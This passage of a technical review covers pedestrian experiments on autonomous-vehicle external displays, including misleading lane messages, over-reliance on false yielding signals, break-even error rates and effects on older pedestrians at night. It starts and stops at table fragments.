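| "Walk" | None | 42% | 53% |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 4% | 47% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4% | 9% |
| "Braking" | None | 16% | 11% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 31% | 11% |
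| "Braking" | "Driving" | 29% | 7% |

When a vehicle in the far lane displayed "Walk" and nothing contradicted it, 24 of the 45 participants hurried into a near lane where the vehicles were not stopping. "Braking" misled far fewer people in the same situation, presumably because it clearly refers to the vehicle displaying it. This gives some support to the official advice against egocentric messages such as "Walk".

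Adding a message to the non-yielding lane usually protected people from a misleading "Walk", but 47% were still misled when the far lane displayed "Walk" and the near lane displayed "Stop". (The article's text attaches this figure to a different combination, but its table of counts is clear.) This may be because some participants took "Stop" to mean that the near vehicle was stopping, as most people did in the 2019 experiment by Fridman and colleagues. However, that misreading should also have caused trouble when the near lane displayed "Walk" and the far lane displayed "Stop", and only 4% were misled there.

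When the vehicle in the near lane showed "Braking", a message on the vehicle in the far lane seemed to make the result worse, raising the rate from 16% to about 30%. That increase is not statistically significant, but it doesn't fit the researchers' general conclusion that a message in the other lane helps.

The label "misled" is based on what people did, not what they believed, so someone who glanced at the traffic, judged the gap correctly and walked would still count as misled if they were quick enough. Some people also cross quickly when there is no message, so the rates of 4% to 11% may be little more than the background rate. The rates near 50% are much harder to explain this way. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022) examines how the same kind of misplaced trust can arise with only one vehicle on the road.

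### What went with serious conflicts

Ye and colleagues then looked for factors that predicted a serious conflict, meaning a PET below 1.5 s. They entered the displays, eye-tracking results, waiting time, workload and participants' attitudes into one model for each lane. In the table, a figure above 1 means higher odds of a serious conflict.

| Factor | Odds in the near lane | Odds in the far lane |
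|---|---|---|
| Misled by the other lane's message | × 5.3 (p < 0.001) | × 2.4 (p < 0.05) |
| 10 percentage points more looking time on far-lane vehicles | × 1.19 (p < 0.05) | × 0.94 (not significant) |
| NASA-TLX score 10 points higher | × 1.08 (not significant) | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| 1 s longer wait | × 1.02 (not significant) | × 1.00 (not significant) |
| The vehicle was yielding | × 0.19 (p < 0.001) | × 0.25 (p < 0.001) |

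Workload and waiting time did not predict conflicts in either lane. The near-lane estimate for workload is fairly precise, with a confidence interval from about 6% lower to 24% higher odds of a conflict for every 10-point rise in workload. Displays in both lanes probably raised workload by less than 10 points, so the increase could account for only a small part of the added danger. Being misled by the other lane's message was much more strongly associated with conflicts.

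The displays were also associated with conflicts. The odds of a serious conflict in the near lane were 7.1 times as high when only that lane had allocentric displays, and 4.3 times as high when only that lane had egocentric ones. When only the far lane had displays, the near-lane odds were 3.1 times as high with allocentric displays, but egocentric displays had no significant effect.

According to the article, some combinations with displays in both lanes alleviated this risk, but only in the sense that the two displays together added less risk than their separate effects would suggest. For allocentric messages in both lanes, the two display terms (1.961 and 1.131) and the negative interaction term (−1.748) sum to 1.344, which still corresponds to odds 3.8 times as high as with no displays.

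Because all these factors are in one model, the figures for the displays are not their total effects. Suppose a far-lane display makes someone look away from the near lane, and this causes a near miss. A model that holds looking behaviour constant leaves out that part of the display's effect, because the display did harm by changing where the person looked. For the same reason, the workload result shows only that workload added no clear information once the model included where people looked, how long they waited and whether they were misled.

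The plain averages don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion, since margins shrank whether workload rose or fell. The model also leaves much of the danger unexplained, because looking at near-lane vehicles for 3 s less would raise the odds of a near-lane conflict by only about 22%, far too little to account for a sevenfold increase.

Participants who trusted AVs or their displays more had serious conflicts in the near lane more often, and those who knew more about displays had them less often. The odds of such a conflict were about four times as high for people who worked or did research in transport as for other participants. This surprising result may be partly due to the small number of people in one of the two groups.

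### How dangerous the small margins were

A PET threshold of 1.5 s is hard to meet in this traffic. The pedestrian in the earlier worked example started after 0.5 s and needed 2.14 s to cross a 3 m lane, which leaves 1.36 s in a 4 s gap. An ordinary crossing in front of a non-yielding vehicle could therefore count as a serious conflict even without a display, and in many cases a difference of a fraction of a second would determine whether it did.

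By the same arithmetic, the average PET of 2.63 s without displays must include crossings in front of yielding vehicles. Anyone who took 2 s to clear the lane in front of a non-yielding vehicle would have had at most 2 s to spare. Yielding vehicles must have raised the average, and their PET also depends on how soon they set off again after the pedestrian has passed. Some of the fall in PET might reflect changes in how people crossed in front of vehicles that were stopping anyway. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare PET separately for yielding and non-yielding vehicles. The conflict model includes whether the vehicle yielded, but this adjusts only for the average difference between the two kinds.

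Slow traffic also makes a short margin less dangerous. A vehicle travelling at 14.4 km/h covers 6 m in 1.5 s, and it could stop in less than 2 m after braking hard. Faster traffic would make the same error more serious, but it might also make people more careful.

The sample was unusual in that 41 of the 45 participants were postgraduates. The article's participant summary lists 35 as transport researchers or practitioners, although a later table reverses the proportions. If most were experts, it is surprising that so many participants still followed the wrong lane's message. All participants were told to pay attention to the information on the vehicles, which may have made the displays more influential than they would be on a street.

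### When both vehicles may stop

Wilbrink and Oehl, at the German Aerospace Center, included the traffic patterns that Ye and colleagues left out. In their experiment, published in February 2026, 40 people aged 20 to 43 stood at the edge of a virtual shared space with a speed limit of 20 km/h. One AV approached from the left and another from the right, each followed by two ordinary cars. Depending on the trial, both AVs, only one, or neither yielded.

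Participants experienced each pattern under four communication conditions, 16 trials in total. In one, the AVs had no display. In another, a cyan light band around the vehicle glowed steadily and began to pulse when the AV yielded. In a third, an augmented-reality display, which people would see through smart glasses, drew the AV's planned path on the road. When the AV began to brake, the path shortened and a white line marked where the vehicle would stop. The last condition combined the light band with the augmented-reality display.

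| Display | Start of crossing when both AVs yielded | Average workload (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 s | 9.5 |
| Light band | 12.7 s | 7.2 |
| Augmented reality | 11.5 s | 4.6 |
| Both | 11.5 s | 4.4 |

The times count from the start of the trial. Yielding AVs started 60 m away, began to brake at 20 m and took about 5.5 s to stop, so they would have stopped about 12.7 s into the trial. Without a display, participants therefore waited about another second after both AVs had stopped. The displays reduced this hesitation. With the light band, participants set off as the AVs stopped, and with augmented reality they set off about a second earlier.

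The light band lowered workload only when both AVs yielded. A likely reason is that a steady glow looked the same on an AV that was never going to stop and on one that had not yet begun to brake, so people learned very little from it. Contradictory signals can't fully explain the result, because both bands glowed in the same way when neither AV yielded.

Augmented reality kept workload lower in all four patterns. It showed exactly where the AV would stop, so participants didn't have to work this out from its speed. To avoid overlapping images, the system showed these cues only for the AV that mattered to the participant. That vehicle is already identified in a simulation, but on a street the glasses would have to identify it correctly. Pedestrians without glasses would get no benefit, which is why Wilbrink and Oehl recommend keeping the light band as well.

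The experiment does not show whether the displays made participants safer. Participants had to let non-yielding vehicles pass, and the researchers analysed start times only when both AVs yielded. They also excluded two people who began to cross before the AVs had started braking. That makes sense when comparing start times, but a test of safety would need to include them. Participants felt safer with every display, even when neither AV was going to stop. In those trials, their average rating rose from 4.45 out of 7 without a display to 4.80 with the light band and 5.75 with the combined version.

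### When only some vehicles have displays

For years after the first displays are introduced, pedestrians would meet vehicles with and without them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such a mixed fleet in *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*. Twenty-four participants watched videos of vehicles passing in a line at 30 or 36 km/h, with gaps of 2 to 6 s, and chose which gaps they would cross in. None, half or all of the vehicles had a display that warned of the risk of crossing.

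*Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025), which reports another experiment by the Ningbo team, describes how these displays work. The light is green while the vehicle is at least 5.1 s away, yellow until it is 3.7 s away, and red after that. In this experiment, all the vehicles kept their speed, and participants knew that none would yield. A green light therefore meant only that the gap was still long, not that the vehicle would stop. Most displays in other experiments show whether the vehicle will stop, so a pedestrian who confused the two kinds could walk out in front of a vehicle, expecting it to brake.

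When every vehicle had a display, people's decisions to cross depended more on the length of the gap than when none did. To illustrate with invented numbers, people might cross in 18% of 3.5 s gaps and 82% of 5.5 s gaps without displays, but in 5% and 95% with them. They would then take fewer risks and miss fewer good opportunities to cross. The displays did not significantly change mental workload or situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next.

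When half the vehicles had displays, participants crossed less often in front of those vehicles, had a higher workload and had lower situation awareness. The overall figure for crossings doesn't show whether participants passed up more of the 2 and 3 s gaps, which would be informed caution, or more of the 5 and 6 s gaps, which would be hesitation.

The vehicles without displays may be the greater concern. According to the team's summary in the 2025 article, when only some vehicles had displays, people responded less to gap length in front of the vehicles without them than when no vehicle had one. The article also cites a 2023 experiment by Song and colleagues, in which people made less safe decisions in front of ordinary vehicles when some other vehicles had displays. A display could therefore help its own manufacturer's vehicles while making other vehicles more dangerous. An experiment that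 measured only behavior in front of vehicles with displays would not detect this effect.

The 2025 experiment compared the three-colour light with five simpler versions that showed only one or two of the colours. In the mixed fleet, none of the simpler versions significantly reduced workload, improved awareness or sharpened people's response to the gap. However, only 11 people provided crossing data for the mixed fleet, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

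Participants also disagreed about the three-colour light. When all the vehicles had displays, a third of participants ranked it as the best version and another third as the worst. Some were unsure whether yellow meant "safe" or "dangerous", and others found the colour changes too quick. These quick changes could unsettle a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at the last moment of green. Crossing the 3.5 m lane at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 s, but the light turns yellow at once and red 1.4 s later, while the pedestrian is still in the lane. The pedestrian will nevertheless be clear 2.6 s before the vehicle arrives.

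Participants in these experiments watched videos and pressed a key, so a wrong decision had no consequences. While watching the traffic, they also had to count odd tones, a task used to measure workload, which left them less attention than a pedestrian with nothing else to do. The finding that displays on every vehicle did not raise their workload is therefore more reassuring, but the counting task may have exaggerated the difficulty of the mixed fleet.

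### Why the workload results seem to conflict

Ye and colleagues found lower workload when only half the vehicles had displays and higher workload when all of them did, whereas the Ningbo team found higher workload when half had displays and no significant change when all did. The arrangement of the traffic may explain the difference.

In the two-lane experiment, every vehicle in a lane had the same equipment, so participants could learn at a glance which lane to read and which to judge by movement. In the Ningbo experiments, vehicles with and without displays came in random order in a single lane, so participants had to switch between reading displays and judging movement from one vehicle to the next. When all the vehicles had displays, participants in the two-lane experiment saw two contradictory messages at once, while those in Ningbo had only one approaching vehicle to deal with.

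On this reading, inconsistency raises workload more than the number of displays does. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it. To test it, researchers would need to show the same message in two lanes and vary the mix of equipment within each lane.

It also raises a doubt about the 2025 article's proposal to put AVs with displays in dedicated lanes. This would spare pedestrians from switching between vehicles in the same lane. But if the next lane carried vehicles without displays, the road would resemble the one-lane conditions in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, where people found crossing easier and left themselves less time.

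### Moving the message off the vehicle

Two other approaches are meant to give pedestrians one message about the traffic as a whole or about the vehicle that matters most. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Optimizing external human-machine interfaces for pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions through mental workload analysis*, Yang moved the risk warning from the vehicle to augmented reality. This version significantly reduced workload whether all or only half of the vehicles in the line had the system. Warnings on the vehicles had not reduced it in either case. Yang tested the augmented-reality version in virtual reality and the vehicle-mounted one with videos, so part of the difference could come from the method. Still, the result agrees with what Wilbrink and Oehl found for augmented reality at the German Aerospace Center.

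Li and colleagues kept the message on the vehicle but used it to warn of other dangers, with colours showing how serious each one was. In virtual reality, 20 participants changed where they looked, had a significantly lower potential risk of colliding with surrounding vehicles and reported less workload. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, lower workload and lower risk did not occur together.

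The idea addresses the problem in the eye-tracking results by drawing attention to the vehicle that could hit the pedestrian rather than the one with the brightest message. But potential collision risk is an indirect measure, and 20 people are too few to show whether fewer pedestrians would be hit. The linked displays in the Sydney experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, also warned about the far lane, but they did not reduce collisions. A pointing display would also be limited by what the AV can detect, and a truck or another car may block a stopped AV's sensors. A pedestrian who has learned to look where the cues point may not look anywhere else.

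## Relying on the display instead of the vehicle's movement

A display can endanger a pedestrian without adding mental workload. Suppose an AV's light comes on whenever the AV is about to stop. A pedestrian who has seen this twenty times has good reason to trust the light, and checking the AV's speed as well starts to seem unnecessary. The pedestrian therefore checks it less, which is dangerous if the light comes on and the AV doesn't stop.

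In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) distinguish "overtrust", an attitude of trust that exceeds what the system can do, from "overreliance", the behaviour that follows from it. A pedestrian can trust a display and still check the AV's speed, so experiments that only ask people how much they trust a display can't show whether they would walk out in front of a moving car.

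A faulty sensor or a software error could cause the false signal. A more ordinary cause is that the AV correctly announces a stop, but for another pedestrian or a queue further on. Someone at the kerb may not be able to tell these cases apart.

### Eighteen correct signals, then a false one

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (online in 2020, in print in 2022), researchers from Delft and Leeds tested what happens when a reliable display fails. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 walked across a one-lane virtual street in a CAVE. In each of 50 trials, an AV came round a blind corner at 48 km/h. A thick white light band on the AV pulsed to show that it was yielding. The band came on in three-quarters of the trials in which the AV yielded. The researchers told participants that a lit band meant the AV was yielding, and that an AV with a dark band might or might not stop.

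Participants saw 18 correct signals in the first 36 trials. In trial 37, the band lit up when the AV was 38 m away, but the AV kept its speed. The same thing happened in trial 50, after six more correct signals.

At the first false signal, 19 of the 53 participants in the analysis (36%) were in the road when the AV passed. This happened in only 4 of the 636 earlier trials (0.6%) in which the AV did not yield and the band stayed dark. Participants could therefore avoid a non-yielding AV when they had only its movement to go by.

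Almost everyone had stopped at the edge of the road before the band lit up, and those caught in the road had started crossing immediately after it did. The AV arrived 2.8 s after the signal. Crossing the 4.19 m lane at 1.4 m/s takes 3.0 s, so even someone who started at once would have been in the road when it arrived. Some participants noticed the mistake and stepped back about a second before the AV reached them.

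*External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), the master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that about 30% of participants actually collided with the AV at the first false signal.

The researchers excluded seven people who often walked out in front of non-yielding AVs even without a signal. Those seven were in the road, or had already crossed it, in 83 of their 126 trials with a non-yielding AV. The contrast between 36% and 0.6% is therefore sharper than it would be for all 60 participants, although the researchers say the statistical results were generally the same.

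The experiment can't establish how much seeing 18 correct signals increased people's reliance on the band, because nobody received a false signal before seeing any correct ones. Perceived risk fell slightly over the first 36 trials and people entered the road sooner, which suggests that they were learning to rely on the band. But they also reported understanding it from the beginning, and the instructions had told them what it meant, so that one sentence of explanation may account for much of their reliance.

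The researchers didn't track people's eyes either. Some participants may not have looked at the AV's movement, while others may have seen that it wasn't slowing but assumed it soon would. That assumption was reasonable for half of them, because in their earlier trials the band had always lit up a second before the AV began braking.

### Trust without much practice

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) found in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* that trust was high from the first trial, though they too had expected it to start low and grow. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, wore headsets and walked along a pavement until a waste container forced them into the road. An AV approached at 30 km/h from 39 m away. Its grille showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not.

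Each participant completed 12 trials. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some saw a green figure on an AV that kept going, and the others saw a yellow hand on an AV that stopped. Participants did what the display indicated in all 207 trials where it was correct. Nobody crossed in the nine trials where it was wrong, and no collisions occurred in the experiment.

This result is compatible with either strong over-reliance or none, so it does not contradict the 36% in the CAVE experiment. Only four or five of the nine participants can have seen the dangerous combination, because the two kinds of error alternated. If each of them had a 36% chance of walking out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none did.

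The other kind of error made participants hesitate. Those who saw the yellow hand waited even though the AV had come to a complete stop, and told the experimenter that the hand was the reason. They also relied on the display over the vehicle's movement, but this delayed them rather than putting them in danger.

Trust in the display, confidence in the AV and perceived safety all dropped sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. The article's statistical tests don't isolate this drop, because they compare the two groups across all 12 trials. Across those trials, the group that saw an error felt safer than the other group (4.3 versus 3.9 out of 5). The trial-by-trial averages are better evidence of the drop, though they come from only nine people.

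In the final questionnaire, only two of the nine people who had seen an error said the car had not behaved as expected. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because people who don't recognize an error are unlikely to become more careful after seeing one.

### Real braking for a queue ahead

In both experiments, the researchers made the display contradict the AV's movement. In the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues at Leeds, the AV really was braking whenever it signalled, and the question was whom it was braking for.

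In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 30 people wearing headsets stood beside a one-lane street, where cars were waiting at a red light 34 m further on. Two vehicles approached at 48 km/h, 3 s apart, and participants could cross between them. The second vehicle was automated and began to brake once the first had passed. In 24 of the 30 trials with each signal, it stopped for the pedestrian. In the other six, it braked more gently, drove past and joined the queue at the light.

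The difference was hard to see early on because, at the published braking rates, the two kinds of AV would differ in speed by only about 3 km/h after one second. The AV heading for the queue would reach the crossing about 3.8 s after the gap opened, still travelling at about 27 km/h.

The AV either had no display, showed a slowly pulsing cyan light band, or flashed its headlights three times. Both signals began when the AV started to brake. The researchers explained neither signal, but British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although the official rules don't recognise this meaning.

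| Signal | Crossed at any time, AV not yielding | Crossed with the AV 6 to 39 m away, AV not yielding | Crossed with the AV 6 to 39 m away, AV yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 11% | 21% |
| Light band | 54% | 7% | 21% |
| Flashing headlights | 57% | 17% | 34% |

The headlights changed when people crossed in front of the non-yielding AV but did not increase the total number of crossings. Without a signal, most of those who crossed set off as soon as the first vehicle had passed, which left enough time. With the headlights, more people set off when the AV was close enough for it to matter whether it yielded. This increase was about the same proportion whether or not the AV was yielding, which is the pattern of over-reliance in the four-outcome analysis.

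This change of timing led to more collisions. Of the 14 collisions, 11 happened in the 174 trials in which an AV with flashing headlights did not yield, a rate of about 6%. The other two conditions had three collisions in 348 trials (0.9%). The headlights led to significantly more collisions than the light band (p = 0.014) or no signal (p = 0.017).

All 14 collisions involved just five participants, so the rates are weak evidence about pedestrians in general. The researchers had already excluded a sixth participant, whom the AV hit in 17 of 18 trials. Most participants either crossed early or waited, whatever the signal.

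The light band caused few collisions, but it also made no significant difference to crossings in the ambiguous range, presumably because participants had to guess what it meant. The white band in the earlier CAVE experiment was also unfamiliar, but the researchers had explained it, and a third of the participants followed it. Together, the experiments suggest that people over-rely on a signal only once they think they understand it. A clearer display could therefore be more useful when it is right but also more dangerous when it is wrong.

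### Feeling safer in front of an AV that keeps going

*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an online experiment on how far a false signal can offset what people see of the vehicle's movement. In the experiment, 149 people aged 19 to 71 watched 12 short videos of a small car or a bus approaching at 30 km/h in a shared space. The vehicle had no display, a steady light band that showed only that it was driving itself, or a band that began to pulse 25 m away to announce that it was yielding. Half the vehicles slowed to 2 km/h. The others kept their speed, including some whose pulsing band falsely announced that they were yielding.

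Each video stopped when the vehicle was 11 m away. Participants then rated their willingness to cross from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Vehicle | No display | Steady band | Pulsing band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, yielding | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Bus, yielding | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Car, not yielding | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, not yielding | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

The pulsing band raised willingness to cross by nearly two points, about the same whether its message was true or false. People were almost as willing to cross in front of a car at full speed with a false signal (3.55) as in front of a car that had nearly stopped and had no display (3.96). The full-speed car, travelling at 30 km/h, would have reached them in 1.3 s.

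Ratings of how much the vehicle's behaviour improved safety followed the same pattern. When the vehicle did not yield, they rose from 2.37 without a display to 3.58 for the car and 3.73 for the bus with the false signal. One sentence in the article describes the car's rating as lower, but the averages show an increase. Part of the car's increase came from having any light at all, since the steady band already scored 3.17.

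Participants still used the vehicle's movement. When the band was pulsing, they were about two points less willing to cross in front of a non-yielding vehicle than in front of a yielding one. Average willingness to cross with the false signal was just below the middle of the scale, and ratings varied widely. Those who found the light helpful were much more willing to cross (r = 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus).

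Speed is harder to judge in a video on a home computer than on a street, which may make people rely more on the display. Lau and colleagues point to a 2020 experiment by Dey and colleagues with a real car, in which people relied mainly on the car's movement when the display contradicted it. But Lau and colleagues also excluded 29 people who had not noticed changes in the vehicle's movement or were unsure about them. Such people have little except the display to rely on, so excluding them probably made reliance on the display look weaker than it was.

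### Trust after repeated errors

Hensch and colleagues measured trust before and after a series of errors. They showed 36 people videos of an AV approaching through a car park at 15 km/h. Participants imagined walking across an empty parking space. A sweeping light meant the AV would let them cross, and a steady light meant only that it was driving itself.

| Rating | After the explanation | After 18 correct trials | After 18 more trials, six of them wrong |
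|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | – | 5.69 | 4.22 |
| Vigilance towards the display (0 to 100) | – | 88 | 91 |

Trust rose after the correct trials, which supports the idea that people learn to trust a reliable display, though the explanation alone had already raised their trust above the midpoint of the scale. After a third of the signals had been wrong, average trust was still at the midpoint, and participants continued to rate the display as useful.

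The experiment doesn't show what people would have done at a dangerous moment, because the light never wrongly signalled them to cross while the AV was on a collision course. In half the errors, the light signalled them to cross, but the AV drove past the parking space without turning in. In the other half, the AV turned into the space without signalling them to cross. The vigilance question was also about the display rather than the vehicle, so the higher score may mean that people paid more attention to the light, not to the AV's movement.

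### Ways to limit over-reliance

Training is the most common proposal. Holländer and colleagues, Hensch and colleagues and the CAVE researchers all recommend it, but none of them tested it. What the training covers could matter a great deal, since so many participants in the CAVE may have followed the light because they had learned what it meant. The CAVE researchers suggest teaching people that a signal may be for another pedestrian or for a crossing further down the road.

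The second false signal in the CAVE comes closest to testing such a lesson. Five of 53 participants were in the road at the second signal, compared with 19 at the first, so a single bad experience seems to have taught most people to check. In the trials between the two errors, participants also entered the road later, losing some of the time that the display had saved. Lee and colleagues saw a similar change, with 13 of their 14 collisions in the first two of three blocks of trials. They also cite a comparison in which drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable, paid more attention to how other vehicles moved than drivers in Britain did.

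Another proposal is to switch the signal on only when the AV is braking. The CAVE researchers tested a version of this by lighting the band 1 s before braking began for half the participants and 1 s after for the others. The late signal gave people a chance to see the AV slow down before they acted, so the researchers expected it to reduce over-reliance. It made no difference at the first false signal, when 10 of 28 people in the early group and 9 of 25 in the late group were in the road. At the second, nobody in the early group was in the road, but five in the late group were (p = 0.019).

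This result is surprising because the first false signal should have looked wrong to the late group. They were used to the band lighting up at about 21 or 31 m, when the AV had been braking for a second, but this time it lit up at 38 m with no braking. The researchers suggest that the early group later learned to wait and see whether the AV slowed down, while the late group had too little time to do this and still benefit from the signal. They add that the difference needs replication.

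A technical link between the brakes and the light would prevent an AV from signaling "yielding" when it isn't slowing at all, but none of these experiments tested one. The link would also stop the light from coming on before the AV brakes, and people crossed significantly earlier with that early signal (p = 0.003). It wouldn't solve the problem in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because the signal there always accompanied real braking.

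Allocentric messages might help with that problem, because "Braking" is true when an AV slows for a queue, whereas "Walk" is not. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, "Braking" also misled far fewer people about the next lane than "Walk" did when nothing contradicted the message. But the white band in the CAVE and the pulsing band in the videos also described the vehicle, and people followed both when they were false. None of the experiments in this section compared the two kinds of message during a failure.

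Pedestrians need to regain some trust after an error, or a display would be useless after its first mistake. But if trust returns at once, as it did in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, the habit of not checking the vehicle's movement may return too. In the CAVE, ratings also recovered immediately, though the early group's trust stayed somewhat lower than before the error. These experiments lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show how careful people would be after months of correct signals.

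### How rare false signals would have to be

A display that makes most crossings safer could still do harm overall if its errors are dangerous enough. The break-even point depends on what happens in front of AVs that are not going to stop. Let r₀ be the chance that a pedestrian is in the road when such an AV passes without a display. Let r₁ be the chance with a correct display and r₂ the chance with a false "yielding" signal. If q is the share of encounters with non-yielding AVs in which the signal is false, the display reduces danger only if

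(1 − q)·r₁ + q·r₂ < r₀

which gives

q < (r₀ − r₁) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)

The CAVE experiment provides two of the three numbers. Without a signal, r₀ is 4 in 636, or 0.63%. With the first false signal, r₂ is 19 in 53, or 35.8%. The experiment does not provide r₁, because its display had no "not yielding" message. As an assumption, suppose that a correct display prevents half of the dangerous crossings, so that r₁ is 0.31%. In the 2026 Minho headset experiment, collisions at the shortest gaps fell by roughly that proportion, from seven to four, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Then

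q < 0.31 ÷ (35.8 − 0.31) ≈ 0.9%

or one false signal in 113 encounters with a non-yielding AV. Over 10,000 such encounters, 63 people would be in the road without a display. With 88 false signals, about 31 would be there because the correct display had not prevented it, and about 32 because they had seen a false one.

The next table varies the assumptions. The last column uses data from the second false signal in the CAVE, when 5 of 53 people (9.4%) were in the road.

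| Dangerous crossings that a correct display prevents | Break-even with people who have never seen an error | Break-even with people who have seen one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 57 | 1 in 15 |
| Half | 1 in 113 | 1 in 29 |
| A quarter | 1 in 225 | 1 in 57 |
| None | any false signal does net harm | any false signal does net harm |

The case in the bottom row is plausible, because the displays in the 2019 experiment from Delft and Munich did not make people warier of non-yielding vehicles. Such a display can still save time, but this calculation does not include that benefit.

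If most AVs yield, the requirement looks stricter as a share of all "yielding" signals. Four in five AVs stopped in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. At that rate, 452 AVs stop for every 113 that don't, so at most one "yielding" signal in 453 could be false.

These thresholds are rough. r₀ is low because the seven boldest participants were excluded. If it were higher, the display could prevent more dangerous crossings and could make more errors before reaching the break-even point. The participants were young, knew what the light meant and could not be hurt. Emergency braking would reduce the number of people hit, but if it prevented the same proportion of collisions in all three situations, the break-even point would not change.

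The calculation also treats r₂ as fixed, although it probably depends on q. If errors are rarer, fewer people will have learned from one, so more will walk out at the next error. If engineers cut the error rate from one in 29 to one in 113, and people became as trusting as participants were before the first error, the display would still only break even.

An error here includes any case where an AV correctly signals that it is stopping for someone else, but a pedestrian thinks the signal is meant for them and the AV then drives past. Better sensors and software would not remove such cases, which could be common on a busy street. None of these experiments measured how often they would occur.

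## Older pedestrians, darkness and practice

Most of the experiments so far tested young adults in virtual daylight, but older people and people walking after dark face a higher risk. In Taiwan, people aged 65 and over account for roughly 70% of pedestrian deaths (Chen and Liu, 2024, *How the Interface of Self-Driving Cars Influences the Road-Crossing Behavior*). Older adults make up 18% of Australia's population but 40% of its pedestrian deaths (Carrigan, McGuckian and colleagues, *The feasibility of a virtual reality hazard perception and gap acceptance task*).

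Older people find it harder to judge the speed of an approaching vehicle, so a display could help them more than others. In a 2007 experiment by Lobjois and Cavallo, older participants without time pressure accepted shorter time gaps as vehicle speed increased. Darkness adds to the problem because pedestrians may have to judge movement from the headlights alone.

On the other hand, older people process information more slowly, so reading a display could take them longer, and they have less time to spare. Chen and Liu's averages imply that older participants needed about 2.5 s to walk across a 3.5 m lane, while young adults needed 1.6 s. In a 4 s gap, that leaves an older person 1.5 s for both the decision and the safety margin, and a young adult 2.4 s.

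### Crossing by day and by night

*Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, January 2026) tested age and darkness together. In a CAVE at Leeds, 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 could walk across a virtual road between two vehicles. The vehicles travelled at 40 or 48 km/h, 3 or 5 s apart. In half the trials, the second vehicle, an AV, began to brake 30 m away. In half of those, a cyan light band started pulsing at the same moment. The researchers had told participants that the band meant "I am yielding". Each person completed 32 trials in daylight and 32 at night, with street lamps and headlights on.

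When an AV yielded, people either set off as soon as the first vehicle had passed or waited until the AV was clearly slowing down. The display made no difference to those who left early, many of whom must have started walking before it came on. Those who waited set off after 6.4 s on average with the display and 7.0 s without it. According to the statistical model, the display saved 0.43 s by day and 0.73 s at night (p = 0.011 for the difference). People waited longer at night than by day only when there was no display.

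The display saved older and younger participants about the same amount of time. The estimated difference was 0.002 s, with a 95% confidence interval of about a quarter of a second either way. This is good evidence that a simple, familiar light doesn't take older people much longer to read. But the older participants still waited about 1.1 s longer than the younger ones. They may also have been fitter than most people their age, since they had volunteered for 90 minutes that involved a lot of walking.

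The display probably helped more at night because the vehicle's movement cues were weaker, not because the display was more visible. In a separate test, participants pressed a button when they first noticed the band, and neither age nor darkness significantly changed how far away it was when they did. However, projected images don't reproduce the brightness of real headlights and LEDs, so this may not hold on a dark street. Results were also less favourable in an earlier headset experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues (2021), where people crossing in front of AVs with displays started later, walked more slowly and felt less safe at night than by day.

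As in many other experiments, the benefit was a shorter wait for a vehicle that was stopping anyway. The band had no "not yielding" message, so it could not warn pedestrians that a vehicle would not stop. Older people crossed in front of non-yielding AVs about as often as younger people did, but they set off sooner. The researchers interpret this as a way to make up for walking more slowly.

### Collisions in the night experiment

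Each block of trials ended with a false signal, in which the AV switched on the band but kept going at 48 km/h, 3 s behind the first vehicle. According to the article's abstract, the false signal mainly affected younger pedestrians. The table compares these trials with trials at the same speed and time gap in which the AV did not yield and showed no signal. The numbers of trials come from the experiment's design.

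| Age group | Collisions without a signal | Collisions with a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 4 in 232 (1.7%) | 1 in 58 (1.7%) |
| Older | 1 in 136 (0.7%) | 0 in 34 |

Younger people therefore had the same collision rate with and without the false signal. The article gives 0.43% without a signal and 1.72% with one, but the lower figure seems to come from dividing the four collisions by all 928 trials with a non-yielding AV, including those with slower vehicles and longer gaps.

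A single collision is far too little data to show that false signals are harmless. In the study's model, a false signal raised the odds of crossing by about 70%, but the confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to nearly a fivefold increase. In the earlier CAVE experiment, the 36% of people who were in the road at the first false signal had already seen 18 correct ones. Participants in *Crossing in the dark* had seen only eight, and half of the false signals came after they had already experienced one.

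There is little reason to think that older people are less likely to over-rely on the displays. In the 2022 experiment by Hensch and colleagues, older participants' acceptance of the display fell less after it malfunctioned than younger participants' did.

### Text, animation and harsh braking

The design of a display may matter more for older people than for others. In Chen and Liu's 2024 headset experiment, 34 children aged 11 or 12, 33 young adults and 31 people aged 65 or over saw AVs approach at a constant 40 or 60 km/h. The AVs had either no display or one of five designs, including the words "Please proceed" and an animated green figure that alternated with text. Participants pressed a button when they saw the AV, when they understood the display, and when they decided to cross. The margins below are calculated as if they then walked across the lane.

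| Age group | Decision time: no display | Text | Animation | Margin: no display | Text | Animation |
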